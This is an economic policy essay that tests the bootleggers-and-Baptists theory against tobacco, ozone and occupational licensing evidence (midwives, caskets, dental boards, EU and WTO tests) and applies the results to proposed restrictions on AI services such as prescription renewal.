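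The 2009 law that let the FDA set standards for cigarettes had the support of both Philip Morris and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. It restricted cigarette marketing and banned most flavours, but not menthol. The agency could not ban cigarettes or require companies to remove all the nicotine. Cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 could stay on sale, but new products needed the agency's permission. Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes, and the law gave its competitors less chance of catching up. They called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

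Smoking has fallen since then, from about 21% of American adults in 2009 to under 12% in 2022. But the law can't be credited with the whole decline, because smoking had been falling since the 1960s, and higher taxes, indoor smoking bans and e-cigarettes all probably helped.

The treatment of new products may even have done some harm. In 2016 the FDA extended its rules to e-cigarettes, which are probably much less dangerous than cigarettes. E-cigarettes then needed an authorization that cigarettes already on the market did not. The agency didn't authorize any until October 2021, when it allowed one made by Reynolds, a cigarette company that had fought the 2009 law.

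### Why some outcomes were better than others

DuPont could make money by replacing its harmful product, while Eastern coal producers and Philip Morris made money by continuing to sell theirs. This is probably the most useful difference between the cases, because a company that profits as the harm disappears has less reason to weaken a rule after it passes.

The successful laws also limited the harm itself. The Montreal Protocol restricted the quantity of CFCs and let companies choose substitutes, and the 1990 sulfur programme likewise restricted emissions and let companies decide how to cut them. Lobbyists could then fight over quotas and permits without doing much damage to the environment. But under the scrubber rule, successful lobbying changed which coal plants burned and how long old plants stayed open. The tobacco law had a similar flaw, because it made a safer product harder to sell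 than an established, deadlier one.

Governments could also tighten the ozone treaty as the measurements came in, which helped. These are only a few cases, though, and they differ in other ways. CFCs had few producers and workable substitutes, while nicotine has millions of addicts.

The economist Dwight Lee argues in Regulation's *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers* that campaigners are usually too disorganized to get as much clean air or national defence as the public wants. Profit-seekers, the bootleggers of his title, lobby harder and win more government support for them, but the resulting policies cost more and achieve less than they should. Lee therefore thinks nobody can predict whether the public ends up with more clean air or less. The scrubber mandate fits this description well, but the ozone treaty achieved much more for its cost than Lee's account would suggest.

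### Can anything count against the theory?

Roger Noll warned that anyone who looks for a regulation's winners will find them, and the warning applies to bootleggers too. Yandle wrote that once people understand the theory, they see bootleggers and Baptists everywhere, which ought to worry his supporters. Because the covert form doesn't need any campaigners and the noncooperative form doesn't need any contact between the two sides, it is hard to think of a law that wouldn't qualify.

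In the scrubber case too, someone who didn't know the outcome might easily have picked the wrong bootlegger. Stricter rules for new plants should please the owners of old ones, but the utilities that owned the old plants also wanted to build new ones, and they went to court to argue that the standard was too strict. The theory still fits, because the coal producers gained.

Smith and Yandle allow some exceptions. They describe the 2008 bank bailout as having a bootlegger without a Baptist. Carden doubted this, because retired people at one of his talks had told him they couldn't afford to live through a recession, so perhaps they were the Baptists. Smith, writing for Reason, found the reverse in taxes on sugary drinks, which had many moral campaigners but nobody who would profit.

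The best reply is that the theory's predictions about the form of rules could prove wrong. Researchers could collect many rules aimed at similar harms and check whether those with profit-minded backers more often exempt existing firms or require a particular technology, and whether rules without such backers are less likely to pass or survive. Berkeley and Philadelphia adopted drinks taxes, which counts against Yandle's claim that a rule needs both groups. But California banned new local drinks taxes in 2018 under pressure from the drinks industry, as a milder version of the theory would predict. McKenzie remembers colleagues complaining that the idea was "too neat and settled", and the complaint has some merit. Without more systematic tests, the theory is more useful for raising suspicions than for proving anything.

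### Deregulation has bootleggers too

Most writing on the theory comes from authors and think tanks that favour less regulation, and they mostly apply it to people who want more. But moral and commercial motives can also combine in support of removing a rule. The moral argument for Utah's waiver for AI prescription refills is that patients die because they can't get their tablets, and the waiver also benefits a company that sells refills.

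Lee replies that people who profit from freedom are "as rare as unicorns". An industry may gain a little from a freer economy, but it usually gains more by lobbying for a special favour. Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, adds that companies tend to support deregulation in general but resist particular measures. The textile firms that stopped objecting to the cotton dust limit may be an example.

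This reply works for freedom in general but not for a particular waiver, because Doctronic doesn't have to share most of the gains from its exemption with the rest of the economy. Yandle's 1983 article also describes firms that began to favor deregulation after new technology made their old protection a burden. AT&T, for example, found more room for growth in the business its regulated monopoly kept it out of than in the telephone network. Anyone who uses the theory against a restriction on AI should therefore apply it to the waiver too.

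### The campaigners may be right

The theory also doesn't address whether the danger is real. The campaigners against smoking were right about cancer, and the scientists who worried about CFCs were right about ozone, even though both had the support of bootleggers. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applies his theory to AI companies that ask for regulation. The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and accepts that many of them are sincere, but neither their sincerity nor their choice of allies shows how dangerous AI is.

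Yandle's defenders can fairly answer that he was explaining how rules pass, not judging them. But some of his defenders do judge them. Carden writes that even if the supporters of occupational licensing care only about the public, "the fact remains that regulations stifle competition." That is usually true, and reduced competition is a real harm, but someone still has to compare it with the harm that the licence prevents. Yandle's own remedy comes closer to making that comparison. He told the Carolina Journal that legislatures should have to publish an analysis of what they are doing and explain it, so that outsiders can check.

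## What occupational licensing shows

For 150 years, American states have decided who may deliver babies, cut hair or wire a house. Their licensing laws differ and began at different dates, so economists can compare them in a way they can't yet compare restrictions on AI. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) points out that people who fear harm and workers who fear competition both tend to support licensing, so the laws also offer the kind of systematic test that Yandle's theory lacks.

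The most thorough study of where licensing laws come from is *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025). It records when 48 states began to regulate each of more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. New laws account for much of the spread of licensing since 1950. The paper estimates that without them, growth in jobs that already needed a licence would have brought the share of workers covered to only 12% by the end of the period, instead of 23%.

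### Why politicians grant licences

Carollo and colleagues begin by modelling a politician who wants contributions from professional associations but also gives some weight to everyone's welfare. Associations tend to support legislators who help them, and both sides know this, so the contributions needn't be bribes. The politician decides how much training a licence requires and sets a fee that covers the cost of running the scheme. The training requirement keeps some people out of the occupation. It may also improve the service, so that customers will pay more for it. Both effects raise the pay of those who remain.

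The politician maximizes contributions plus ψ times total welfare, where ψ is the weight he gives welfare relative to contributions. An association will offer him up to what the licence is worth to its members, so he counts a dollar gained by an organized worker as 1 + ψ and a dollar gained by anyone else as ψ.

Suppose the licence in the imaginary town prevented no harm. The ten sellers would gain $15,000 a month and patients would lose $18,750, so the town would lose $3,750 overall. The sellers could offer the council up to $15,000 for the licence. The council would refuse only if 3,750 × ψ were more than 15,000, meaning that it cared more than four times as much about welfare as about contributions.

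The model also explains why a useful rule may end up too strict. For the public, required training should increase only until another hour is worth no more to customers than it costs the average worker. An association's members instead compare the extra hour with their own costs, which are often close to zero because most licensing laws exempt at least some existing workers. The members therefore want more hours than the public does. If training cost them more than it cost the average worker, they would want too few hours, but Carollo and colleagues expect this to be less common.

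In the model, associations prefer rules that customers value, because such rules raise demand as well as restricting supply. We would therefore expect states to license dangerous occupations more often even if politicians care only about contributions. If they do, that is good for the public, but it doesn't prove that lawmakers were motivated by the public interest.

### Riskier work gets licences sooner

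States license dangerous work more than safe work. To measure danger, Carollo and colleagues started with a government survey of what workers do in each job, including how serious their mistakes can be. But having a licence might persuade workers that their job is risky, so the researchers trained a statistical model to predict each occupation's scores from the written description of its tasks alone. They then applied the model to official job descriptions from 1939 and 1977 as well as recent ones.

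Researchers scored occupations on how critical their decisions are, how complex their tasks are, and how much workers deal directly with people. An occupation that scores one standard deviation higher on criticality or complexity is about 7 percentage points more likely to face regulation in a given state. The figure for contact with people is 9 points. The pattern mostly holds within broad groups such as health care, so differences between groups, like those between doctors and factory workers, don't fully explain it.

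The kind of rule also tends to fit the risk and complexity of the work. In 2020, states tended to use licences for work that was both risky and complex, certification for work that was complex but not especially risky, and registration for work that was risky but not complex.

The timing of regulation also partly fits a safety motive. The first occupations that states regulated, such as doctors, pharmacists and lawyers, were among the riskiest and most complex. By 1950 legislatures had moved on to hairdressers and manicurists, and the average newly regulated occupation was no riskier than the average job. Barbers and cosmetologists score below average on both criticality and complexity, yet every state licenses them.

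These are correlations, and something else about risky occupations could explain them. Still, they make it hard to conclude that licensing has nothing to do with danger.

### Competition and organization also matter

If incumbents use licences to keep competitors out, new competition should make licences more likely. Testing this by counting immigrants in each occupation could give a misleading result, because immigrant barbers might avoid a state that was about to restrict barbering, or go where customers were already plentiful.

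Carollo and colleagues instead predicted how many immigrants each occupation would receive, using the period of mass migration from Europe before 1940. Suppose 10,000 Italians arrive over five years. If 5% of earlier Italian migrants live in Ohio, and 2% of those in other states are barbers, the predicted number of new Italian barbers in Ohio is 10. The researchers added up these predictions for all countries of origin and divided by the number of native-born barbers. The resulting measure of competition depends on events in Europe and on where earlier migrants lived and worked, not on what Ohio's legislature was planning. They then compared the same occupation in the same year across states.

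One extra predicted immigrant per native-born worker over five years raised the chance of regulation by about 11%, and the effect was slightly larger for licences alone. An inflow of that size is enormous, and the estimate was much smaller for immigration measured over ten years, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. A legislature that sincerely distrusted foreign training might also have reacted this way. But many of these laws required American citizenship, which has no obvious bearing on competence. A historian of Wisconsin's 1913 accountancy law thought the citizenship rule was important for protecting the young American profession from British accountants.

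To test the influence of organized professions, Carollo and colleagues collected the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine occupations, including nursing, law and accountancy. They compared states where nurses, for example, had just organized with states where nurses had not, in the same year. This rules out anything that affected nurses everywhere at once and any permanent difference between the states. Before the associations were founded, the likelihood of regulation had not been diverging between the two groups of states. Within five years of an association's founding, the chance that the state regulated the occupation rose by over 20 percentage points.

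Civil engineers are a useful check because their national society at first opposed licensing. New state associations of engineers had no visible effect on regulation, so an association's aims seem to matter, not just the profession's maturity. One weakness of the design is that workers who want a law may form an association to get it. The Maryland nurses' association wrote in 1906 that state registration had been the main early work of nearly all such societies. Even in that case, the founding date marks the start of a campaign that succeeded.

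### Mild rules grow and few disappear

States later replaced more than half of their certification and registration rules with licences. Change in the other direction is very rare. Less than 5% of the policies in the data were permanently repealed, usually because a court struck the law down or it reached its expiry date. Many of the repeals affected trades that had almost vanished, such as horseshoeing and watch repair.

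Carollo and colleagues take this as a sign that licensing is often stricter than it should be. It is some evidence for that, but a rule that works well would also survive. Changing anything in American government is also hard, as Carpenter and Moss noted in discussing cotton dust.

States also copy each other. Between 1870 and 1940, the chance that a state would start regulating an occupation in a given year was 1.9% on average, and it was 2.8 percentage points higher if all the neighbouring states already regulated that occupation. A badly designed rule can therefore spread without much new lobbying.

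Carollo and colleagues retell a story, possibly apocryphal, from a 1952 report. A governor asked a trade's representatives whether they wanted a licence to protect the public or to raise prices, and their spokesman replied, "Governor, we're interested in a little of each." The data suggest that trades do seek licensing for both reasons.

### What licences do to workers and customers

A law with mixed motives might still do more good than harm. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) is the broadest attempt to add up the effects of licensing. It uses occupations that some states license and others don't. Dental assistants, for example, need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. Kleiner and Soltas tested whether pay or employment was unusual where an occupation had an unusually high share of licensed workers, compared with the same occupation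 in other states and with other occupations in the same state.

Hartley and Kleiner (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, used surveys from 44 countries and found that licensed workers earn 6% to 19% more than similar unlicensed ones. Simple comparisons like this are less convincing because people who get licences may differ in other ways, which could explain some of the gap.

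According to Kleiner and Soltas, moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raises wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and cuts employment by 29%. These figures imply that total pay in the occupation falls by roughly a sixth.

Kleiner and Soltas inferred gains and losses from people's choices. If a licence made an occupation a better deal for workers, more people would enter it. If customers thought the better service was worth the higher price, they would spend more on it in total. Kleiner and Soltas found neither increase, and they estimate that licensing an occupation reduces the total value that workers and customers get from it by about 12%.

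Customers bear about 30% of the loss from licensing. If a licence adds $10 to the price, they value the improvement in quality at about $8. The other 70% falls on workers, whose higher pay covers only about 60% of the cost of the training. Existing workers are often exempt from the new requirements, so the burden falls on people who enter later. This helps explain why workers lobby for licensing even though it makes workers worse off.

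These results cover only occupations on which states disagree. Every state licenses doctors and lawyers, so there is no unlicensed state to compare them with. Kleiner and Soltas found that customers value licences more in occupations that more states license. If that trend continued to universal licensing, the licence would raise what customers are willing to pay by 50%, and the public would gain. This is an extrapolation, but it counts against using the 12% figure to argue for abolishing medical licences.

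They also had to assume that customers judge risks correctly and that bad work hurts nobody else. They admit that these assumptions may fail for construction workers, who can injure passers-by, and for electricians, because some homeowners may wrongly think a handyman can do the same job. Defenders of licensing say its purpose is to protect people from such dangers.

### Hiring someone to fix the house

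For many home repairs, customers can now judge a professional by something other than a licence. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues studied a website where people hire home improvement professionals in *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020). The data covered more than a million requests that customers posted in 2015, according to *Research*, an article in the builders' magazine JLC.

Farronato and colleagues studied a website where people hire professionals and can see whether the site has verified a professional's licence. The date this information appeared varied for reasons unrelated to customers, so the researchers could measure how much it changed whom people hired. It had very little effect compared with price and reviews. They found the same in a separate survey of consumers.

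Licences may still be useful even if customers choose by reviews. If the law requires every electrician to have a licence, customers may reasonably take it for granted and look at the reviews. In the published version of their study, Farronato and colleagues (2024) report some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes, so a licence might matter more where there are no reviews.

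Farronato and colleagues also compared states and occupations with stricter rules to those with looser ones, which tests the rules more directly. Where rules were stricter, there was less competition and prices were higher, but customers didn't give higher ratings and were no more likely to use the website again.

### The midwives

The best evidence that a licence can save lives comes from childbirth in the early twentieth century. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) studies laws requiring midwives to have a licence, which spread across the United States between 1900 and 1940. In those years about one mother died for every 150 births. The leading cause was puerperal fever, an infection of the reproductive tract that a midwife or doctor could pass on with unwashed hands.

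At the beginning of this period, most women gave birth at home with either a doctor or a midwife, so one person was responsible for the outcome, which is rarely true in a modern hospital. Twenty-two states passed midwife licensing laws by 1940, and 18 of them had records of deaths from both before and after. Anderson and colleagues compared the change in maternal deaths in these states with the change over the same years in states without a new law, and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War. If that share stayed the same, the death rate among their patients fell by about 18%.

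Deaths from tetanus and from blood poisoning unrelated to childbirth did not fall more in the states that passed these laws, as they should have if hygiene had been improving generally there. Deaths among mothers had not started to fall faster before the laws, and there was no sign that people were hiding them under other causes. Data from cities, some of which had passed their own laws, gave a similar result.

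To license a midwife, eight of the 18 states required only some basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Even these least demanding laws reduced deaths by about 5%. Deaths seem to have fallen further in states that required midwives to graduate from a school, but the difference could be due to chance. Anderson and colleagues found no evidence that the laws reduced the number of professional midwives, though they had no data on the untrained neighbours and relatives who also delivered babies.

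The politics behind these laws looked self-interested. Doctors, who competed with midwives for patients, led the campaign against midwives and blamed them for puerperal fever. Yet studies from the time found more deaths among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Doctors may have seen more of the difficult births, but they also overused forceps and carried infections from their other patients. Many midwives were black or foreign-born and had little political influence.

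The doctors had identified a real danger, and rejecting everything they asked for would have led to more deaths. But many of them wanted to abolish midwifery altogether, and others supported licences only because they thought abolition impractical. Abolition would have sent women to the doctors, who had a worse record, or left them with nobody.

### Adding rules to existing rules

Later restrictions in health care have less to show for themselves. Anderson and colleagues review several studies of what happened when states tightened rules that already existed:

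- Morris Kleiner and colleagues studied nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, in 2016. Some states barred them from prescribing controlled drugs, such as strong painkillers. The bans had no detectable connection with infant deaths, but check-ups for healthy children cost more where they applied.

- Sara Markowitz and colleagues looked in 2017 at laws that make certified nurse-midwives work under a doctor's supervision. They found no evidence of any effect on birth weight, length of pregnancy or injuries to babies, but mothers were more likely to have a caesarean section.

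- Kleiner and Robert Kudrle examined the teeth of Air Force recruits in a study published in 2000. Recruits who grew up in the states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than the others, although basic dental work cost more in those states.

Critics of licensing often go further. Miron (2026), in *Freeing Workers to Work*, argues that the existing evidence does not support the claim that licences keep out bad providers. The evidence on midwives is an exception. Hall and Horwitz, in *Midwifery Licensing*, make a narrower complaint about modern laws that stop midwives from practising independently. They say these laws raise costs, reduce access, and may make women and infants less safe. Their complaint is compatible with the earlier success, because midwives learned under the first licences to wash their hands and recognize when to call a doctor, whereas the modern laws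 make trained midwives depend on doctors.

### Why the results differ

| Rule | What it replaced | Price or access | Safety or quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First midwife licences | No rules in most places | No sign of fewer professional midwives | Deaths among mothers down 7–8% |
| Strictest rules for dentists | Looser licensing | Higher prices for basic work | No difference in recruits' teeth |
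| Ban on nurse practitioners prescribing controlled drugs | Wider powers for licensed nurses | Costlier check-ups for children | No connection with infant deaths |
| Stricter rules for home services | Looser rules | Less competition, higher prices | No gain in ratings or repeat use |

Differences in prior training probably explain much of the pattern. Midwives might have had no training at all before the first licences, so a few hours of instruction could do a lot of good. Nurse practitioners have already trained for years, so there is less for another rule to improve.

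The harm from a bad job matters as well. A careless midwife could kill her patient, while most bad home repairs are a nuisance and an expense. Customers also differ in how well they can protect themselves. A homeowner can read reviews and check whether the tap still drips, but a woman giving birth in 1910 could not see bacteria on the midwife's hands.

Finally, some people who can't afford a licensed professional will do the job themselves, hire someone worse, or go without, and the resulting harm can cancel out the licence's benefit. In the imaginary town, with the higher of the two error rates, the licence prevented two hospital admissions a month but left 500 patients without a renewal. If one in 250 of those patients were hospitalised because they had no tablets, the licence would not reduce admissions overall. A cheap licence such as the early midwives' does less of this harm because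 it drives fewer people out of the work.

### Disasters that the averages miss

Defenders of licensing reply that satisfaction scores and averages can't reveal the rare disasters that licences exist to prevent. They have a good point about reviews. Suppose one electrical job in 10,000 causes a fire that does $500,000 of damage, and a stricter licence halves the risk. The licence is then worth $25 a job, which could justify a higher price. In a million jobs it would prevent 50 fires. If each of those 50 customers would have left one star instead of five, the average rating would rise by 0.0002 stars, which is too small to detect. The effect could be even smaller, because a fire may start years after the customer has left a review.

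The reply works less well against the other studies, because Kleiner and Kudrle used dental examinations and the studies of nurses measured deaths and injuries. Even so, a study that finds no effect on infant deaths may have missed a small effect, because infant deaths are now rare. The midwife study could detect a change of 7% partly because so many mothers were dying.

But if defenders justify a licence by rare disasters, somebody should be counting those disasters. Fire departments, insurers and coroners keep records, and a profession that wants to keep its licence could pay for a study of them. Without that evidence, the possibility of an unseen disaster would justify a licence for almost anything. The argument also supports licensing only the dangerous part of a job. The risk of fire, for example, is a reason to check who installs a fuse box but not who hangs a picture.

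### How far this applies to AI

None of these economists was studying AI, so applying their results to it involves some guesswork. Their findings about politics probably apply best. AI could increase competition much faster than immigration did, and many of the professions it threatens have long been organized. Those professions are therefore likely to seek restrictions whether or not AI is dangerous, and states may copy each other's restrictions and keep them for decades. However, midwives and immigrant workers had little political power, while large AI companies can afford plenty of lobbyists, so the contest over AI restrictions should be less one-sided.

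The estimate of a 12% loss doesn't apply to AI, because most of that loss comes from the time each new worker spends in training, and an AI company needs to get its product through a test only once. If approval cost $10 million and the product had 10 million customers, the test would cost $1 per customer. A ban with no such test could leave the public much worse off than an ordinary licence would.

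Mistakes also cluster more when one model serves millions of people. Suppose clinicians renew a million prescriptions a year and make a harmful mistake in one of every 1,000. That produces about 1,000 mistakes, scattered among thousands of clinicians, and the total changes little from year to year. Now suppose an AI model renews the same number of prescriptions and harms nobody in 99 years out of 100, but in the other year a flawed update harms one patient in ten. The model also averages 1,000 mistakes a year, but all 100,000 happen in that one year. A ten-year study would have about a 90% chance of recording no mistakes, which would make the model look perfectly safe.

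The defenders' argument about rare disasters is therefore stronger for AI than for electricians. Human mistakes aren't fully independent either, since a whole generation of doctors overused forceps. But those doctors had to unlearn the habit one at a time, while an AI company can correct its model for every patient on the same day if somebody notices the problem.

Regulators can test an AI system and estimate its risk before any patient uses it. If the system renews 3,000 prescriptions without a harmful mistake, a regulator can be about 95% confident that its true rate of harmful mistakes on similar cases is below one in 1,000. Doctors can work through the same cases, so regulators can compare the results instead of relying on doctors' claims about which is safer.

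A basic test for a previously unchecked AI product resembles the first midwife licences, which did much of their good at low cost. Requiring a doctor to sign off on every decision by a system that has already done well in such tests looks more like the later restrictions on nurses. The comparison is loose because a test result applies only to cases like those tested and to the version of the model that took the test. An AI company may replace its model within days of the test, whereas a nurse's abilities change little in the days after her examination.

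## Observable features that separate protection from rent extraction

Legislators can read the text of a new AI rule, even though they don't have a century of data to consult. Courts, trade tribunals and the European Union (EU) have had to decide whether a rule protects the public or only the people who asked for it. They often judge a rule by its design because that is easier to examine than the motive behind it.

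### The casket cases

From 1972, Tennessee allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets. Two independent shops sold them anyway, and they sued when the state's funeral board ordered them to stop. Becoming a funeral director took two years, and students at the state's only accredited mortuary college testified that caskets and urns took up at most 5% of the course.

The challengers were unlikely to win, because American courts review most economic rules under a "rational basis" test, which a rule passes if a judge can think of any legitimate purpose it might serve. In *Craigmiles v. Giles*, Judge Boggs (2002) nevertheless rejected Tennessee's justifications and struck the restriction down. The state had argued that a leaking casket could spread disease. But state law let families bury a relative in a homemade casket or in none at all, and it let a friend give them a casket but not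 sell them one. Nothing in the evidence suggested that funeral directors sold safer caskets than the casket shops did, but they charged more, generally at markups of 250% to 600%. If the state was worried about dishonest sellers, it could have applied its rules on honest dealing to the shops without making anyone study embalming.

Two years later another appeals court upheld a very similar law in Oklahoma, which required would-be casket sellers to embalm 25 bodies. Chief Judge Tacha (2004), in *Powers v. Harris*, held that a state may shield a local industry from competition for its own sake, provided it breaks no other federal law. Tacha called handing out such benefits "the favored pastime of state and local governments" and warned that forbidding it would endanger a great many laws. Tacha told the casket sellers to take their complaint to the voters. Legislators had already introduced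 a bill to help them three times, but it had never got out of committee.

The question came up again in Louisiana when the state's funeral board told the monks of an abbey to stop selling the wooden caskets they made. Judge Higginbotham (2013), in *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille*, sided with the monks and rejected Tacha's view. He held that a state may favour an industry if the public gets something in return, but that protecting the industry is not a sufficient purpose by itself. He added that judges may imagine a purpose for a law without having to imagine facts to support it.

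The courts' method in these rulings is more useful than their verdicts. The rational basis test is so lenient that a rule that fails it probably deserves to, but a terrible rule can still pass. Tacha did not doubt that Oklahoma's rule might be wasteful.

### The dentists of North Carolina

Who administers a rule can matter as much as its wording. The leading American case on this is the Supreme Court's *N.C. State Bd. of Dental Examiners v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2015), which arose from a dispute over teeth whitening. North Carolina law gave practising dentists six of the eight seats on the state's dental board. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during the dispute had earned substantial fees from whitening teeth.

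By 2003 other businesses were offering teeth whitening for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. A dentist ran the investigation, while the board's hygienist and its consumer member took no part. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that unlicensed dentistry is a crime, although the state's law did not mention whitening. The board also suggested that shopping malls consider evicting the businesses, which eventually stopped offering whitening.

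The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accused the board of restraining trade. The FTC rejected the board's safety defence, citing a wealth of evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe. The board replied that it was part of the state and therefore exempt. According to SCOTUSblog, the Supreme Court ruled against the board 6–3. A board controlled by competitors is exempt only if the state actively supervises it, so someone with no stake in the market must review the substance of its decisions and be able to veto them.

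The Court was concerned that people in the dentists' position easily confuse their own interests with the state's goals, though it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. Justice Samuel Alito disagreed. The ABA Journal's *SCOTUS smiles on nondentist teeth whiteners, allows antitrust action against dentistry board* reports that he considered the board "unmistakably a state agency" and thought this should have settled the case.

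### Disguised restrictions in trade law

Trade tribunals face a similar problem when a country blocks an import on health grounds. World trade rules permit such a ban unless it is a "disguised restriction on international trade".

The best-known advice on spotting protectionism comes from a 1996 World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling on Japanese liquor taxes. Japan taxed imported spirits such as vodka more heavily than shochu, a spirit made mostly in Japan. The WTO's Appellate Body declined to determine what Japanese legislators had intended. It said that a tribunal can usually recognize a protective measure from "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure", and it treated the large gap between the tax rates as part of the evidence.

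The American tobacco law of 2009, which Philip Morris had supported, later failed a test of this kind. It banned clove cigarettes, most of which came from Indonesia, because sweet flavours attract young smokers. But it allowed menthol cigarettes, nearly all of which were made in America. The United States argued that banning menthol would send millions of smokers in withdrawal to their doctors and create a black market. The Appellate Body rejected this argument because those smokers could still have bought ordinary cigarettes, and it ruled for Indonesia in 2012. The clove ban wasn't a bad idea for that reason, since Congress could have removed the unfairness by banning menthol too. A biased rule sometimes needs to be widened rather than repealed.

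Trade law misses a large class of rent-seeking because it tests for discrimination against foreigners. A ban that excluded domestic and foreign AI companies equally, to benefit a domestic profession, would usually pass.

### The European test for professional rules

EU Directive 2018/958 is a closer model for AI rules. Before a member state creates or tightens a rule on who may practise a profession, it must show that the rule is proportionate. It has to identify the risk and explain why existing law, such as consumer protection law, doesn't address it. It must also consider milder measures and check that it treats comparable risks similarly. Where relevant, it should consider whether technology has narrowed the gap between what professionals and their customers know. Purely economic reasons can't justify a rule, so a member state could not rely on the argument that won in Oklahoma.

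The directive calls for objective and independent assessments, but each government assesses its own proposals. This is a weakness because a ministry that has already promised a profession the law it wants can usually find fault with the alternatives.

Taken together, these tests suggest eight features to look for in a restriction on AI. Each of them can mislead.

### 1. The scope follows the hazard

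A safety rule should cover whatever creates the danger and nothing else. If it instead covers everything a profession sells, it probably does more for the profession's income than for safety. *Occupational Licensing* (Klein, 2022) describes a Missouri rule that required people who braided hair in African styles to have a cosmetology or barber's licence. The licence required at least 1,000 hours of training, which cost more than $10,000 on average and had nothing to do with braiding.

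Licensing boards can also expand the range of work they regulate. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, watched Tennessee's board of alarm installers consider a programmer's AI facial-recognition system, which schools and hospitals could use to keep out people not allowed on the premises. The board decided that this was close enough to installing alarms to need a licence, she told Hughes (2025) in *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise*. Getting one would have taken months, and the programmer said that competitors caught up in the meantime.

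But a poor fit doesn't prove a rule is useless. Less than 5% of the training Oklahoma required was about caskets. Judge Timothy Tymkovich, who agreed with Tacha about the result but not about protectionism, pointed out that the state's board had used its powers against funeral directors who abused their customers. The licence was also older than internet casket sales, and old rules often fit badly because the market has changed.

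### 2. The AI system faces a human comparator

A list of an AI system's mistakes means little unless it is compared with the measured performance of the people the system would replace, or with the results of having no service if that is the real alternative.

The FTC made this kind of comparison for caskets. In its 2008 review of the market, it found no evidence that independent sellers were significantly harming customers. Funeral homes had a worse record. The FTC had regulated them since the 1980s because they hid prices and made grieving families buy bundles of services they didn't want.

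A comparison of error rates can still mislead if the two sides handle different cases. Suppose an AI system handles only easy cases and gets 0.5% of them wrong, while 80% of human specialists' cases are hard. If the specialists get 4% of the hard cases and 0.2% of the easy ones wrong, their overall error rate is about 3.2%, more than six times the system's, even though they make fewer mistakes than the system on easy cases.

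### 3. A route to approval exists

One observable feature is whether a restriction includes a route to approval, meaning a test or procedure by which an AI product could earn the right to do the restricted task. A rule without one would keep out even a perfect system. People who oppose an AI system because it makes mistakes should be able to say how few mistakes would satisfy them.

A federal court upheld Missouri's old requirement for hair braiders despite an "imperfect" fit, but in 2018 the legislature replaced it with a sensible alternative that consists of a $20 fee, a training video of four to six hours, and inspections.

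Some routes to approval are open in theory but hard to use in practice. The Louisiana monks could have qualified to sell their caskets, but according to Higginbotham, they would have needed a parlour for thirty people, a display room for six caskets, embalming facilities and a full-time funeral director. American e-cigarette makers also had a route from 2016, but the government took five years to authorize a single product. Useful evidence therefore includes how many applicants have passed, how much time and money they spent, and whether the test measures the danger. An AI rule that required a one-year apprenticeship would fail on the last point because software can't serve one.

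### 4. Lawmakers considered something milder

If a cheaper rule would prevent the same harm, the extra restriction costs the public money without adding protection. The Illinois General Assembly's *PRIOR Act*, a bill about occupational rules, lists sixteen ways of protecting customers, from the mildest, market competition, to the most severe, an occupational licence, with insurance, inspections and certification in between. Anyone proposing a licence would have to supply evidence of significant harm. Legislative staff would then have at least nine months to recommend the mildest remedy for that harm, such as inspections for dirty premises or a stronger law on deceptive practices for fraud. The bill reserves licences mainly for work where customers can never tell good providers from bad ones and no institution guides them.

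A milder rule may look adequate but fail in practice. After France banned asbestos in the 1990s, Canada, which exported it, complained to the WTO that rules on safe handling would have been enough. The WTO panel doubted that such rules could protect builders or people doing their own repairs, and the Appellate Body let the ban stand in 2001. The panel recognized that French makers of substitutes might profit, but regarded this as a natural consequence of banning a product.

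The Illinois approach also puts the burden of proof on people who fear harm. That works for hair salons, whose risks are known from long experience, but less well for a new technology if its worst accidents haven't happened yet.

### 5. Competitors don't decide, enforce or complain

The North Carolina dental board is fairly typical. Slivinski (2025) reports in *The Case Against State Occupational Licensing Boards* that about 85% of America's 1,700 or so licensing boards must by law give a majority of their seats to people active in the profession. In 23 states, a trade association effectively controls the nominations to at least one board. Slivinski works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would abolish most licences, but anyone can check these facts in the statutes. He also found that no state had reduced the profession's control of its dental board since the Supreme Court's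 ruling, and three had increased it.

Allensworth spent years watching licensing boards at work for her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025). She argues that they are often hard on unlicensed outsiders and too lenient with licence-holders who have harmed people. But she doesn't attribute this to greed alone. She told Hughes that board members are experts in their profession and not in regulation, so they don't understand how their rules slow the profession's response to new technology. Slivinski cites research from Idaho in which more than half of the enforcement actions only checked whether people had a licence.

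Who files a complaint is also informative. The formal complaint against the Louisiana monks came from an owner of several funeral homes who chaired the legislative committee of the state's funeral directors' association.

Competitors are sometimes right, however. The doctors who campaigned against midwives, for example, were right about puerperal fever. A sensible regulator will listen to competitors but leave the decision to someone who isn't one.

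### 6. Compliance doesn't mean paying the backers

A rule deserves extra scrutiny if people can obey it only by buying something from its supporters. Some cosmetology boards, for example, reserve seats for the owners of beauty schools, which charge tuition for the training the boards require. A rule that exempts its supporters deserves just as much scrutiny. In the 1970s New Orleans banned food carts from its French Quarter but exempted vendors who had worked there for at least eight years, which left two vendors in business.

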